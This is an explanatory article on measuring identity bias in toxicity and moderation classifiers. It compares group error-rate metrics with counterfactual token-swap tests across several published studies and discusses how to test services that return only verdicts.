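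On other topics, the word list had no such advantage. Both methods produced good versions for about half of the comments about Judaism or about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and for just over a third of those about transgender people, though the researchers tried the word list on only 20 comments per topic. Swaps are difficult partly because people rarely name the majority. They write "transgender athletes" but usually call other athletes just "athletes", so "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind. In such cases, it may be best to remove the identity term instead of replacing it.

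*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) used human-written edits to train a model that changes the identity group mentioned in a text. Its rewrites matched human rewrites better than those of rule-based systems did. The model learned to find all the words that refer to the same person and change them together, which avoids sentences like "She and his friends". *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to write both versions from scratch, starting from 1,508 combinations of a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity in gay men and straight men. These pairs test how chatbots answer users, not how classifiers score comments.

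More natural swaps do not necessarily make better training data. Bauer and colleagues trained a Dutch hate speech classifier on counterfactuals from four methods. In two methods, a language model wrote the new sentences. In a third, a language model only filtered word swaps by probability. They then tested the classifier on 34 short templates, half of them toxic, filled with 85 identity terms. The table shows their CTF results.

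| Training data | Toxic templates | Harmless templates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Language model, free choice of terms | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| Language model, fixed list of terms | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Swaps filtered by sentence probability | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Dictionary of matching terms | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 |

The probability filter gave the best average, although it often produced ungrammatical sentences. It also supplied 49,104 training examples, more than twice as many as any other method, which may have helped. These values can't be compared with those of Garg and colleagues, because the Dutch study compares predicted labels, not scores. The 2021 paper by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues uses another scale, the logit, the logarithm of *p*/(1 - *p*) for a score *p*. On that scale, a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 counts about four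 times as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

All four corrections reduced the average gap by a third or more, nearly eliminating it on harmless templates but roughly doubling or tripling it on toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suggest that unrealistic training sentences may be the cause. A simpler explanation is that the corrected classifiers flag less. On real comments, they caught about 80 percent of offensive posts, down from 91 percent. The original classifier may have flagged nearly every toxic template, whichever group it named, but flagged harmless templates only for some groups. Its gap would then be small on toxic templates and large on harmless ones. A classifier that flags less would no longer flag harmless templates for any group but would start to miss toxic ones for some.

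## Can a classifier pass one kind of test and fail the other?

A classifier can pass either kind of test and fail the other, as Garg and colleagues pointed out when they introduced the CTF gap. Group metrics reflect every difference between the comments about two groups. A swap test changes only the identity term, but it may use sentences that nobody would write. In one experiment on toxic comments, the two approaches gave opposite results about which gender the classifier treated worse.

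### Two small examples

Suppose that in a test set, "Muslim" appears only in comments about food and "Christian" only in comments about elections. A classifier scores every harmless comment in the set at 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags none of them, so the false positive rate is 0 for both groups. But it gives 0.9 to any election comment that contains the word "Muslim". "The Christian candidate will probably lose" scores 0.2, while "The Muslim candidate will probably lose" would score 0.9, so the CTF gap on the election comments is 0.7. The false positive rates are correct for this test set, but the rate for "Muslim" would rise if the set included harmless election comments containing that word.

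In the second example, the classifier ignores identity terms, so no swap changes any score and the CTF gap is 0. But it gives angry language higher scores, and harmless comments about Muslims contain more angry language than harmless comments about Christians. As a result, it flags 30 percent of the former and 5 percent of the latter. A swap test can't detect this difference, because replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" leaves the angry language unchanged.

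Both examples fit one equation. Take the harmless comments about group *h*, put the name of group *g* in them, and let *r*(*g*, *h*) be the share that the classifier then flags. With *M* for Muslims and *C* for Christians, *r*(*M*, *M*) and *r*(*C*, *C*) are the ordinary false positive rates, and:

$$r(M,M) - r(C,C) = \big[r(M,C) - r(C,C)\big] + \big[r(M,M) - r(M,C)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the word in comments about Christians. The second is the effect of everything else that differs between the two sets of comments. In the first example, the equation is 0 = 100 - 100 percentage points, and in the second, it is 25 = 0 + 25. A group metric measures the left side. A swap test measures something close to the first bracket, although the CTF gap averages absolute changes in score and so can't be negative.

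On template sentences the second bracket is always 0, because every term appears in the same sentences. This makes the two kinds of test more closely related. If template *j* scores *a* with one term and *b* with another, each with subscript *j*, and there are *n* templates, then:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} a_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} b_j\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} |a_j - b_j|$$

The difference between the two terms' average scores can't exceed the average size of the change in score when one term is swapped for the other. The same holds for false positive rates if *a* and *b* are verdicts of 0 or 1 on harmless templates. A classifier that passes the swap test on templates therefore also passes a group test on them.

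Even on templates, a classifier can pass a test that compares average scores or false positive rates across identity terms and fail one that swaps the terms. Suppose two harmless templates score 0.1 and 0.9 with "gay", but 0.9 and 0.1 with "deaf". Both terms average 0.5 and have the same false positive rate at any threshold, yet swapping them changes each template's score by 0.8.

### What each test needs and what changes its result

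| | Group metrics | Token-swap tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Real comments or templates, sorted by identity | The same text plus altered copies |
| Toxicity labels | Necessary | Unnecessary for the calculation |
| Question for human judges | Is this comment toxic? | Do both versions deserve the same score? |
| Relevant feature of the scores | Their order (AUCs and AEGs) or their side of a threshold (error rates) | The size of the change |

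The last row matters when comparing classifiers. Squaring every score leaves all the AUCs and AEGs unchanged, but it multiplies the difference between two versions of a comment by the sum of their scores, because *x*² - *y*² = (*x* - *y*)(*x* + *y*). Here is the effect on three versions of "Some people are ...", which scored 0.98 with "gay", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.02 with "straight" in Garg and colleagues' baseline model:

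| Swap | Change in the original score | Change in the squared score |
|---|---|---|
| gay and straight | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| gay and Muslim | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Muslim and straight | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Halving every score would halve every CTF gap, but a site that also halved its threshold would flag exactly the same comments as before. Squaring every score would also usually shrink the gap on harmless comments, because most of them have low scores. A lower CTF gap is therefore weak evidence that one classifier is fairer than another unless their scores are on a similar scale.

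The scale also matters within a single classifier. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that high-scoring comments change less, and thought this was important for work on the CTF gap. One likely reason is that a classifier usually computes a number of any size and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If an identity term adds 1 to that number, it can raise a score of 0.38 to 0.62, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.98.

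Measures that use only the order of scores have the opposite weakness. If all harmless background comments score 0.100 and all harmless subgroup comments score 0.101, the negative AEG is 0.5, its maximum, although no reader or moderator would notice the difference. For this reason, *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) places the AEGs between a fairness metric and a significance test.

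### A smaller swap gap with a larger group gap

Garg and colleagues also checked how their corrections affected equality of odds. Across all pairs of identity terms, they calculated the average difference in true negative rates, which is the same as the average difference in false positive rates. They did the same for true positive rates.

| Model | CTF gap, harmless comments | True negative rate gap | True positive rate gap |
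|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, weakest | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, strongest | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |

The strongest logit pairing almost eliminated the CTF gap, but it only halved the differences in false positives and made the differences in detecting toxic comments about a third larger. A developer who looked only at the CTF gap would have missed the other two results.

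The row for blindness shows how much a swap test can miss. That model cannot tell the 35 training terms apart, so for those terms, the remaining gap of 0.039 must come from the rest of the comments or from chance. This gap corresponds to the second bracket of the equation, measured on comments from a real forum.

The larger true positive gap probably comes from toxic comments with asymmetric counterfactuals, which made up about a third of the toxic comments that the strongest model newly missed. If such comments are more common for some groups than others, a model that ignores the identity term will miss more of the abuse aimed at those groups.

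The two goals did not always conflict. The weakest logit pairing halved the CTF gap, and both of its group gaps were smaller than the baseline's. However, the paper gives no margins of error, and the drop in one group gap from 0.082 to 0.078 could be chance.

### The same models on balanced comments

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, changed the test set instead of the model. They trained three language models on Jigsaw's data and compared how well each one did on comments about marginalised and non-marginalised groups. Then they repeated the comparison on a balanced set. For every comment about one group, this set also has copies about the others, made by replacing the identity terms. These are some of the differences in true positive rate:

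| Model and attribute | Original comments | Balanced comments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.111 | 0.036 |
| RoBERTa, race | 0.127 | 0.011 |
| BERT, religion | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| RoBERTa, religion | 0.030 | 0.160 |

For gender and race, most of the gap disappears once the groups appear in the same comments, as it would in the second example. For religion, the gap looks fairly small on the original comments but is larger on the balanced ones, as in the first example. Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that a balanced dataset improves the fairness scores. The scores improved in 19 of their 27 comparisons, but the true positive gap for religion grew in all three models.

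The result for religion has another possible explanation. The balanced set keeps a comment's original label even when a swap produces an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that changing the identity term can change whether the comment is toxic. A model that stops flagging a comment after such a swap may be right, in which case the measured gap exaggerates the bias.

### Opposite answers about gender

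In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) make the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They trained models with corrections designed for one kind of fairness and then measured both kinds. For toxicity, they used Civil Comments about women or men, excluding those where neither gender was clearly the main one. For the swap test, they used software to change the gendered words in each comment and compared the verdicts on the original and altered versions.

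One correction adds gender-swapped copies of the training comments. The others aim for equal treatment of the groups. Undersampling removes examples of over-represented combinations of gender and label, and reweighting gives the rarer combinations more influence. The table shows results for BERT, averaged over five runs. All values are differences in percentage points, and a positive value means the rate is higher for women. The false positive figures are the published true negative figures with the sign reversed.

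| Training | False positives, real comments | False positives, swapped | Toxic comments caught, real | Toxic comments caught, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | -1.28 | +0.73 | -2.77 | +2.33 |
| Swapped copies | -1.52 | +0.24 | -2.62 | +0.36 |
| Undersampling | -0.37 | +1.34 | +1.61 | +4.56 |
| Reweighting | -0.39 | +1.05 | +2.09 | +4.92 |
| Undersampling and swapped copies | -0.57 | +0.11 | -1.66 | +0.14 |

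With ordinary training, the model flags harmless comments about women less often than harmless comments about men. Yet changing a harmless comment to be about a woman makes the model slightly more likely to flag it. By the equation above, the other words in comments about women must lower their false positive rate by roughly 2 points, which more than offsets the effect of the gendered words.

Training on swapped copies reduced the effect of a swap by two thirds or more but did little to reduce the differences between real comments. Reweighting brought the false positive rates on real comments closer together but more than doubled the effect of a swap on toxic comments. Toxic comments make up 10.0 percent of the training comments about women and 12.1 percent of those about men. Reweighting gives the toxic comments about women extra influence, which likely increased the effect of a swap by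 teaching the model to treat female words as a stronger sign of toxicity.

Chen and colleagues say that each type of correction increases bias on the other type of metric. For swapped copies, the increase from 1.28 to 1.52 points is smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence is much weaker than for undersampling and reweighting. Combining swapped copies with undersampling reduced all four differences. But the difference in toxic comments caught on real text varied by nearly 2 points from run to run, so that improvement is uncertain.

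They also compared the share of all comments that each model flagged, and the results show how a group metric can mislead. With ordinary training, the share was 2.8 points lower for women. Oversampling, which repeats under-represented examples, cut this gap to 1.2 points. If the test comments were toxic at the same rates as the training comments, a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 2.1 points, so oversampling replaced a gap that was too large with one that was too small by about as much.

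Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in gender bias when they trained models to predict people's occupations from online biographies. They measured the difference in true positive rate between women and men, combined over 28 occupations. For BERT, reweighting lowered this gap from 7.5 to 4.6 points on real biographies and from 1.5 to 0.4 points in the swap test. Swapped copies lowered it to 0.1 points in the swap test but only to 6.5 on real biographies. A correction that improves both test results on one dataset can therefore worsen one of them on another.

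Chen and colleagues also used the biographies to test a real classifier that ignores identity terms. They trained a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight, then set the weights of explicit gender words such as "she" and "Mr" to zero. The swap gap became exactly 0 for every occupation, but most occupations still had a gap between real women and men. The model still used other words that can indicate gender.

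### What experiments on templates can settle

Bauer and colleagues came closest to repeating this comparison in 2025. Besides CTF for Dutch hate speech, they measured the departure from equality of odds, which fell from 0.53 for the original classifier to between 0.11 and 0.36 after training on swapped sentences. The swap-based correction therefore seems to have improved the group metric as well. But they measured both on templates, where reducing the effect of swaps also limits the differences between groups. The result does not show that the correction would make error rates more equal on real Dutch comments.

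*When to Invoke* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models that judge implicit hate speech. It reports one measure of how much judgments of the same sentence vary when the group changes, and another of how stable judgments are across groups. Every test sentence is hateful, so neither measure can show whether a model wrongly flags harmless comments about some groups.

Czarnowska and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They searched 146 papers on social bias in language processing and found 26 metrics that compare a model's performance across groups. Of these, 22 fit one of three forms:

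- A pairwise comparison takes the difference between every two groups and averages the results. Garg and colleagues' true positive and true negative rate gaps have this form.
- A background comparison sets each group against a reference, such as all comments or the original version of a sentence. It covers the false positive equality difference, the AEGs and the CTF gap.
- A multi-group comparison uses the results for all groups at once, as Prabhakaran and colleagues' score range does.

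Each form has a group version and a swap version. The group version calculates a result over all comments about each group and then compares the groups. The swap version compares the groups within each sentence and then averages over sentences. Because of that difference in order, one test found no gap in the example with "gay" and "deaf" and the other found a gap of 0.8. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs are among the four metrics that don't fit, because they need a different calculation for the background than for the group.

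Czarnowska and colleagues then applied many of these metrics to two sentiment classifiers and a model that finds names in text. They found signs of bias for most of the seven attributes they tested, with disability the most affected and nationality the least. Different metrics could give very different results for the same group. For "cis" people, the false negative equality difference showed prominent bias in a sentiment model while the false positive equality difference showed none, because the model treated the group differently only in positive sentences.

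Both of those are group metrics, so choosing the right family isn't enough. Czarnowska and colleagues think the most important choice may be what a metric measures, such as false positives, false negatives or raw scores. In their comparison, 13 of the 16 group metrics that fit their forms use a model's verdicts, while all the swap metrics use its probabilities. A typical group metric and a typical swap metric could therefore disagree because of the threshold instead of the swapping.

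Their experiments used only templates, so they could not produce the kind of disagreement in the second example, where harmless comments about one group are angrier than those about another. The experiments are good evidence that the details of a metric matter, but they can't show how often group metrics and swap tests would disagree about a toxicity classifier on real comments.

### Which result matters more?

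Supporters of swap tests argue that real data is full of coincidental patterns, so a difference between groups can't show that identity caused it. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. In the second example, a developer could equalise the false positive rates by lowering the score of every comment that contains "Muslim". The classifier would then give different scores to sentences that differ only in the group they name, and it would probably miss more abuse of Muslims. The developer could avoid this by running a swap test first, which would show that the word had no effect on the scores.

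Supporters of group metrics can reply that a swap test checks only the words on its list. The occupation model had a perfect result on that test but still treated women and men differently. Altered sentences may also be ungrammatical or make no sense, whereas group metrics use the comments as written. A swap gap of 0 also does not show whose harmless comments a site removes most often.

Garg and colleagues call the two kinds of fairness complementary, and the equation supports this, since neither the total difference nor the effect of the identity term determines the other. A site choosing between classifiers should give more weight to error rates on its own comments, because they measure the mistakes its users will experience. The effect of the identity term is often more useful to a developer trying to repair a classifier.

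### What practitioners chose

Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, studied how people who build machine-learning systems weigh the two kinds of test. They asked 24 practitioners to choose one of three toxicity classifiers for a hypothetical social media platform, then surveyed them about their reasons. The first classifier was a standard BERT model. The second had extra training to give the same verdict whichever identity a comment names, and the third had to reach similar accuracy on comments about different groups.

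The practitioners saw overall accuracy first, then accuracy on comments about particular groups, then the verdicts on four sentences with swapped identity terms. Finally, they ran ten tests of their own choice. They picked a model after each step:

| After seeing | Standard model | Model trained for swaps | Model trained for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Accuracy by group | 42% | 8% | 50% |
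| Swapped sentences | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Their own tests | 38% | 46% | 17% |

At each of the first three steps, the most popular model was the one trained for whatever the practitioners had just seen, even though the two corrected models were almost equally good on both measures. The verdict stayed the same across identity terms for 73.6 percent of comments with the model trained for swaps, 72.3 percent with the one trained for groups, and 49.7 percent with the standard model. The average difference between accuracy on minority groups and overall accuracy was 4.5 and 4.6 points for the corrected models and 6.0 for the standard model. These accuracies give toxic and harmless comments equal weight. The practitioners were reacting to the particular groups and sentences on the screen, which made two very similar models look different.

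Many who preferred the standard model wanted to catch as much abuse as possible, and one wrote that "we would rather overpredict toxicity than underpredict". Others worried about removing harmless comments that mention minorities. Those who chose the model trained to handle identity swaps said that changing the identity should not change the result. One practitioner objected that the model labeled everything harmless when "most of those sentences are a little toxic".

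The final vote is weak evidence that practitioners value swap tests more. Everyone saw the swapped sentences after the group results, which may have influenced the choice, and Ashktorab and colleagues did not test for this. When asked which view had helped most in judging fairness, the practitioners ranked the ready-made group results first. They also struggled to invent test sentences. The ones they wrote were either clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and none was an insult for one group but harmless for another.

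## How are these tests applied to moderation systems that return a verdict instead of a score?

Many current moderation systems return only "allowed" or "blocked", sometimes with a category such as "hate" or a coarse grade. Guard models, which are language models trained to check text against a safety policy, often work this way, as do general language models used as judges. Subgroup AUCs and the CTF gap require a score, so anyone testing such a system has to recover a score from it or use only error rates.

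### How much a verdict leaves out

Services that return scores make it possible to see what a verdict would have hidden. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services. One of their test sets was ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of statements about groups, in which the hate is often implicit. They balanced it between hateful and harmless statements. On balanced data, accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is also the AUC of a system that returns only verdicts. Their results therefore give an AUC for each service with and without its scores:

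| Service | AUC from scores | AUC from verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.872 | 0.703 |
| Perspective | 0.829 | 0.616 |
| Amazon | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Microsoft | 0.670 | 0.598 |
| Google | 0.650 | 0.627 |

(The published error rates for OpenAI imply a verdict AUC of 0.81, so one of the paper's figures for that service must be wrong.)

Perspective ranks second by its scores and fourth by its verdicts. At the audit's threshold, it flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless statements and missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones, so about three quarters of the pairs of one harmless and one hateful statement were ties. Subgroup AUCs also lose information when they are computed from verdicts, and the loss can differ between groups, depending on where their scores lie relative to the threshold.

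A coarse grade loses less information than a verdict. Suppose a system graded the 13 comments in the earlier example "low" up to a score of 0.5, "medium" up to 0.8 and "high" above that. Four of the five measures would keep the values they have with the full scores, and the BPSN AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.625.

### Using the probability of the verdict

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the probability of its verdict can serve as a score. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked models to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it alone. Hu fixed the beginning of the answer, read the log probabilities of the two options, written *ℓ* with a subscript, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1:

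$$P(\text{flag}) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}$$

This score has few ties and works with all the measures, but its exact values are less trustworthy than the order in which it ranks comments. All six general-purpose models in the study were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 - *p*)), by a constant called a temperature, which made the calibration error 2.8 to 6.0 times smaller.

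The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUCs and AEGs stay the same, but it can widen or narrow the CTF gap. Suppose two versions of a comment have log-odds of 6 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.953. Dividing both log-odds by a temperature of 3 widens the gap between the probabilities from 0.045 to 0.150. If the log-odds are 3 and -3, the same correction narrows the gap from 0.905 to 0.462. Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem, because the temperature then divides every gap by the same number.

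Some providers hide the probabilities a model assigns to its verdicts, as OpenAI does for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model in Hu's study. Even when they are available, a reasoning model's probability for its verdict describes only the last step, and another run might reason differently and reach the opposite verdict.

Another option is to prompt the model for a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Hu found these ratings better calibrated than the verdict probabilities. But they allow at most 20 different scores, ten for each verdict, and a model that nearly always outputs 8 or 9 would produce mostly ties.

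### Asking the same question again

If a system reveals only its verdict, a tester can submit each comment several times and use the share of "blocked" verdicts as the comment's score. This helps only if the verdicts vary between submissions. Hu's models always chose the most probable word, and three runs with different random seeds gave almost identical error rates.

When the answers vary, using only a few runs per comment pulls the AUCs towards 0.5. Suppose a system blocks a toxic background comment in 90 percent of runs and a harmless subgroup comment in 60 percent. If the scores were these exact probabilities, the pair would be in the right order and count 1 towards the BPSN AUC. With one run per comment, it counts 0.65 on average, with five runs 0.86, and with 20 runs about 0.99. Two systems are therefore comparable only if the tester runs both the same number of times.

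In a swap test, the same variation can look like bias. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the system blocks the two versions of a comment. With one run of each, the chance that the verdicts differ is:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The part in square brackets is how often a version would get a different verdict on a second run, averaged over the two versions. Only the last term comes from the swap. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, the verdicts differ in 52 percent of cases, but 48 of those 52 percentage points are noise. A system that ignored identity terms and blocked a borderline comment half the time would still change its verdict in half of all swaps.

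Running each version twice measures the noise, which the tester can subtract, but keeping the direction of the changes is simpler. The share of comments blocked with "gay" minus the share blocked with "straight" averages *p* - *q*, because random changes cancel out. The CTF gap uses absolute differences, so random changes inflate it on average. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and the tester runs each version five times, the gap will average about 0.25 although its true value is 0.

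Verdicts can also change because of the wording. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested moderation models from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, as well as Perspective, on altered text and found significant robustness problems. A swap test would be more convincing if it also replaced some words unrelated to identity, to show how often any replacement changes the verdict.

### Five commercial services

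*Lost in Moderation* used both group metrics and swaps. The researchers sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The queries drew on four datasets and covered eight identity groups. The researchers ran the group and swap experiments in spring 2024 and again that summer, and the results were consistent.

To compare groups, the researchers computed false positive rates, false negative rates and the pinned AUC, which they call the most reliable threshold-free measure for this purpose. Borkan and colleagues had abandoned the pinned AUC by then, but using it is less of a problem here because the researchers balanced toxic and harmless texts within each group. Google's service had a pinned AUC of 0.49 for Jewish people on ToxiGen, about what random scores would give, and the reason can be seen only in the verdicts.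 The service flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements.

The researchers found that the services over-flagged content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and under-flagged hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. The services also missed much implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people, so both errors could affect the same group.

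The swap test paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". This gave 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts from *HateXplain*. Each result is the dominant version's score minus the marginalised version's, so a negative result means the marginalised version scored higher.

The two kinds of test agreed best on LGBTQIA+ people. Terms for this group raised the scores of every service in both sets of sentences, with an average difference of -0.24 for "gay". The tests were also consistent for Asian and Latino people. Terms for these groups often lowered the scores, which would help to explain why the services missed some hate speech.

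They agreed less well on Black people. The services over-flagged content about them, but swapping "white" for "black" had only a small effect. The paper's example sentences suggest one reason:

| Sentence | Average score across services |
|---|---|
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 |
| Being White is fun | 0.33 |
| Being Male is fun | 0.18 |

"White" is a poor neutral baseline here, because it seems to raise the score about as much as "Black" does.

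The results conflicted most clearly for Google's service on content about Muslims. Its false positive rates were very high, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" did not produce the large difference the researchers expected. They suggest that other words, such as "Islam", caused the false positives, although "Islam" was also on their list of terms to swap. Google's service might instead raise its scores for religion in general, as Fryer and colleagues suspected Perspective did. The evidence from real posts is also limited, because 97 percent of the 4,140 pairs about Muslims were hateful, leaving only about 120 harmless ones.

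The researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and estimated which words had contributed most to each score. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27 percent of Microsoft's false positives, 20 percent of Amazon's, 18 percent of Google's, 15 percent of OpenAI's and 6 percent of Perspective's. Many of the other false positives described hateful events, argued against hate or used slurs without hateful intent. Removing the effect of identity terms in neutral sentences would therefore leave most of these errors uncorrected.

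### Flags and scores from the same service

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues looked only at harmless text that services wrongly flag or score too high. They tested Perspective, Google, OpenAI, the guard model Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude, which they gave a moderation prompt. Their data included 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 texts meant to resemble what people generate with AI, mainly plot summaries of films and television episodes.

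For services that return flags, their measure is a group's false positive rate divided by the overall rate. A value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags harmless texts about the group twice as often as harmless texts in general. For services that return scores, they divide the group's median score by the overall median. OpenAI's service returns both, which allows a direct comparison on the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues:

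| Group | OpenAI, ratio from flags | OpenAI, ratio from scores |
|---|---|---|
| LGBT | 3.59 | 2.26 |
| straight | 1.83 | 2.55 |
| disability | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| non-Christian | 0.10 | 0.39 |

OpenAI's service flagged no harmless sentences about disability, although the typical one scored 1.8 times as high as the typical harmless sentence overall. Someone who saw only the verdicts would find no bias against disabled people, but it could appear in the verdicts if OpenAI lowered its threshold, even if the model stayed the same. The score and verdict columns also lead to different conclusions about whether the service treats LGBT or straight people worse.

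This makes the services hard to compare. Perspective's highest ratio, only 1.58, is a ratio of medians, while those for Llama Guard and Claude are ratios of error rates. Proebsting and colleagues conclude that Perspective does better than the others, but a median describes a typical text and can miss a small share of very high scores.

The researchers did not swap terms within pairs, but their template results serve a similar purpose because every term appears in the same sentences. The next table compares the worst-treated group on the templates with the worst-treated group on all the short texts, which include the templates as a minority:

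| Service | All short texts | Templates only |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | LGBT (1.58) | LGBT (3.60) |
| Claude | white (1.97) | white (5.15) |
| Google | non-Christian (1.20) | Christian and non-Christian (2.16 each) |
| Llama Guard | white (2.33) | non-white (1.75) |
| OpenAI, flags | non-Christian (2.19) | LGBT (3.59) |

OpenAI's service does worst on non-Christian religions in the full data but produces almost no false positives for them on the templates. One reason is that OpenAI trained the service on similar templates, which makes them an unreliable test of it. The real comments may also be harder to classify. When the researchers read 50 of OpenAI's false positives from the short texts, they judged that 42 were about politics and that 23 contained biased speech against an identity group. Some of those 23 may have deserved a flag despite their labels in the dataset.

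In a regression that controlled for text length, slurs and other identities, mentioning a non-Christian religion still multiplied the odds of a wrong flag by about 3.1 for OpenAI, 3.8 for Claude and 5.4 for Llama Guard. The controls rule out some explanations, but comments that mention these religions could still differ from the others in how heated they are.

On the templates, Google's service has the same ratio for Christian and non-Christian terms, which fits the idea that it reacts to religion in general. However, its categories include "Religion & Belief" and "Health", and Proebsting and colleagues used the highest score in any category, so a high score may mean only that the service correctly recognised the topic. Anyone testing a service with many categories should first decide which ones would lead a site to remove a comment.

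The mix of texts can distort the ratios too. On the AI-related texts, OpenAI's flags had a ratio of 5.05 for men, the highest of any group. About half of the texts about men came from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Most of the texts about women were film plots, and 13 percent came from that dataset. If OpenAI's dataset is harder to classify, the ratio for men would be high even if the service treated men and women alike.

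Proebsting and colleagues submitted each text only once because of the cost. Random variation in the verdicts has little effect on a false positive rate over thousands of texts, since wrong flags on some texts offset missing flags on others. It would have mattered more in a swap test that counted changed verdicts.

### Language models as judges

Two systems can apply very different standards to the same sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found systematic differences across 125 groups in where the systems drew the line between harmful and acceptable content. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service flagged slurs even in sentences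 such as "All [slur] are great people", while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment.

Site policies complicate swap tests. Replacing a neutral group name with a slur changes one system's verdict but not another's, and either result is defensible, depending on whether the site's policy bans slurs outright. The tester needs to know the policy before treating the change as bias.

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity instead of changing whom the text mentions, and counted how often a language model changed its hate speech verdict. An earlier version (2024) tested four models with both explicit and implicit markers, and took the changed verdicts as evidence that models handle dialects poorly. The share of changed verdicts varied by ethnicity and was lower for larger models. This approach needs no scores and can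 reveal bias that tests based on identity terms miss. But the share of changed verdicts alone doesn't show whether a marker makes the model stricter or more lenient.

A low share can also mislead if a model gives nearly everything the same verdict. Hu tested six general models and four guard models on seven sets of about 200 texts, with each set split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless texts, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. A model like Llama-3.1-8B could do well in a swap test on harmless comments because it flags most of them.

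Guard models raised fewer false alarms than general models, but several missed more harmful content outside the areas they were designed for. Hu's data contain only about 100 harmless statements about groups, too few to compare individual groups reliably. A swap test on each model would need many more of these statements, along with the false positive rate for every group.

### Repeating the older results after Perspective closes

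Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After the service closes on 31 December, researchers won't be able to use it to repeat old experiments or check new sentences.

Tests of Perspective were already hard to repeat exactly. Borkan and colleagues named the two model versions they compared, but Hartmann and colleagues report in their survey of Perspective research that Jigsaw later retrained the model without letting users choose a fixed version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed in the other direction. Two studies that used Perspective a year apart may therefore have tested different models.

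The survey preserves some of the record by releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Where a dataset has toxicity and identity labels, researchers can still use these scores to calculate subgroup AUCs or error rates at any threshold. They can't run a new swap test, because that requires scores for altered sentences that nobody submitted. The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be available.

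Old swap results on long comments may be unreliable because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters. Changing an identity term after that point could not affect the score, so the test would show no bias however the model treated the word.

Results from the alternatives can also be hard to repeat. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind it can change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights, but they take their definition of harm from a prompt, so changing the prompt may change the verdicts. To let others repeat a result, a researcher should use a downloadable model and publish its exact version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the verdict on every comment.
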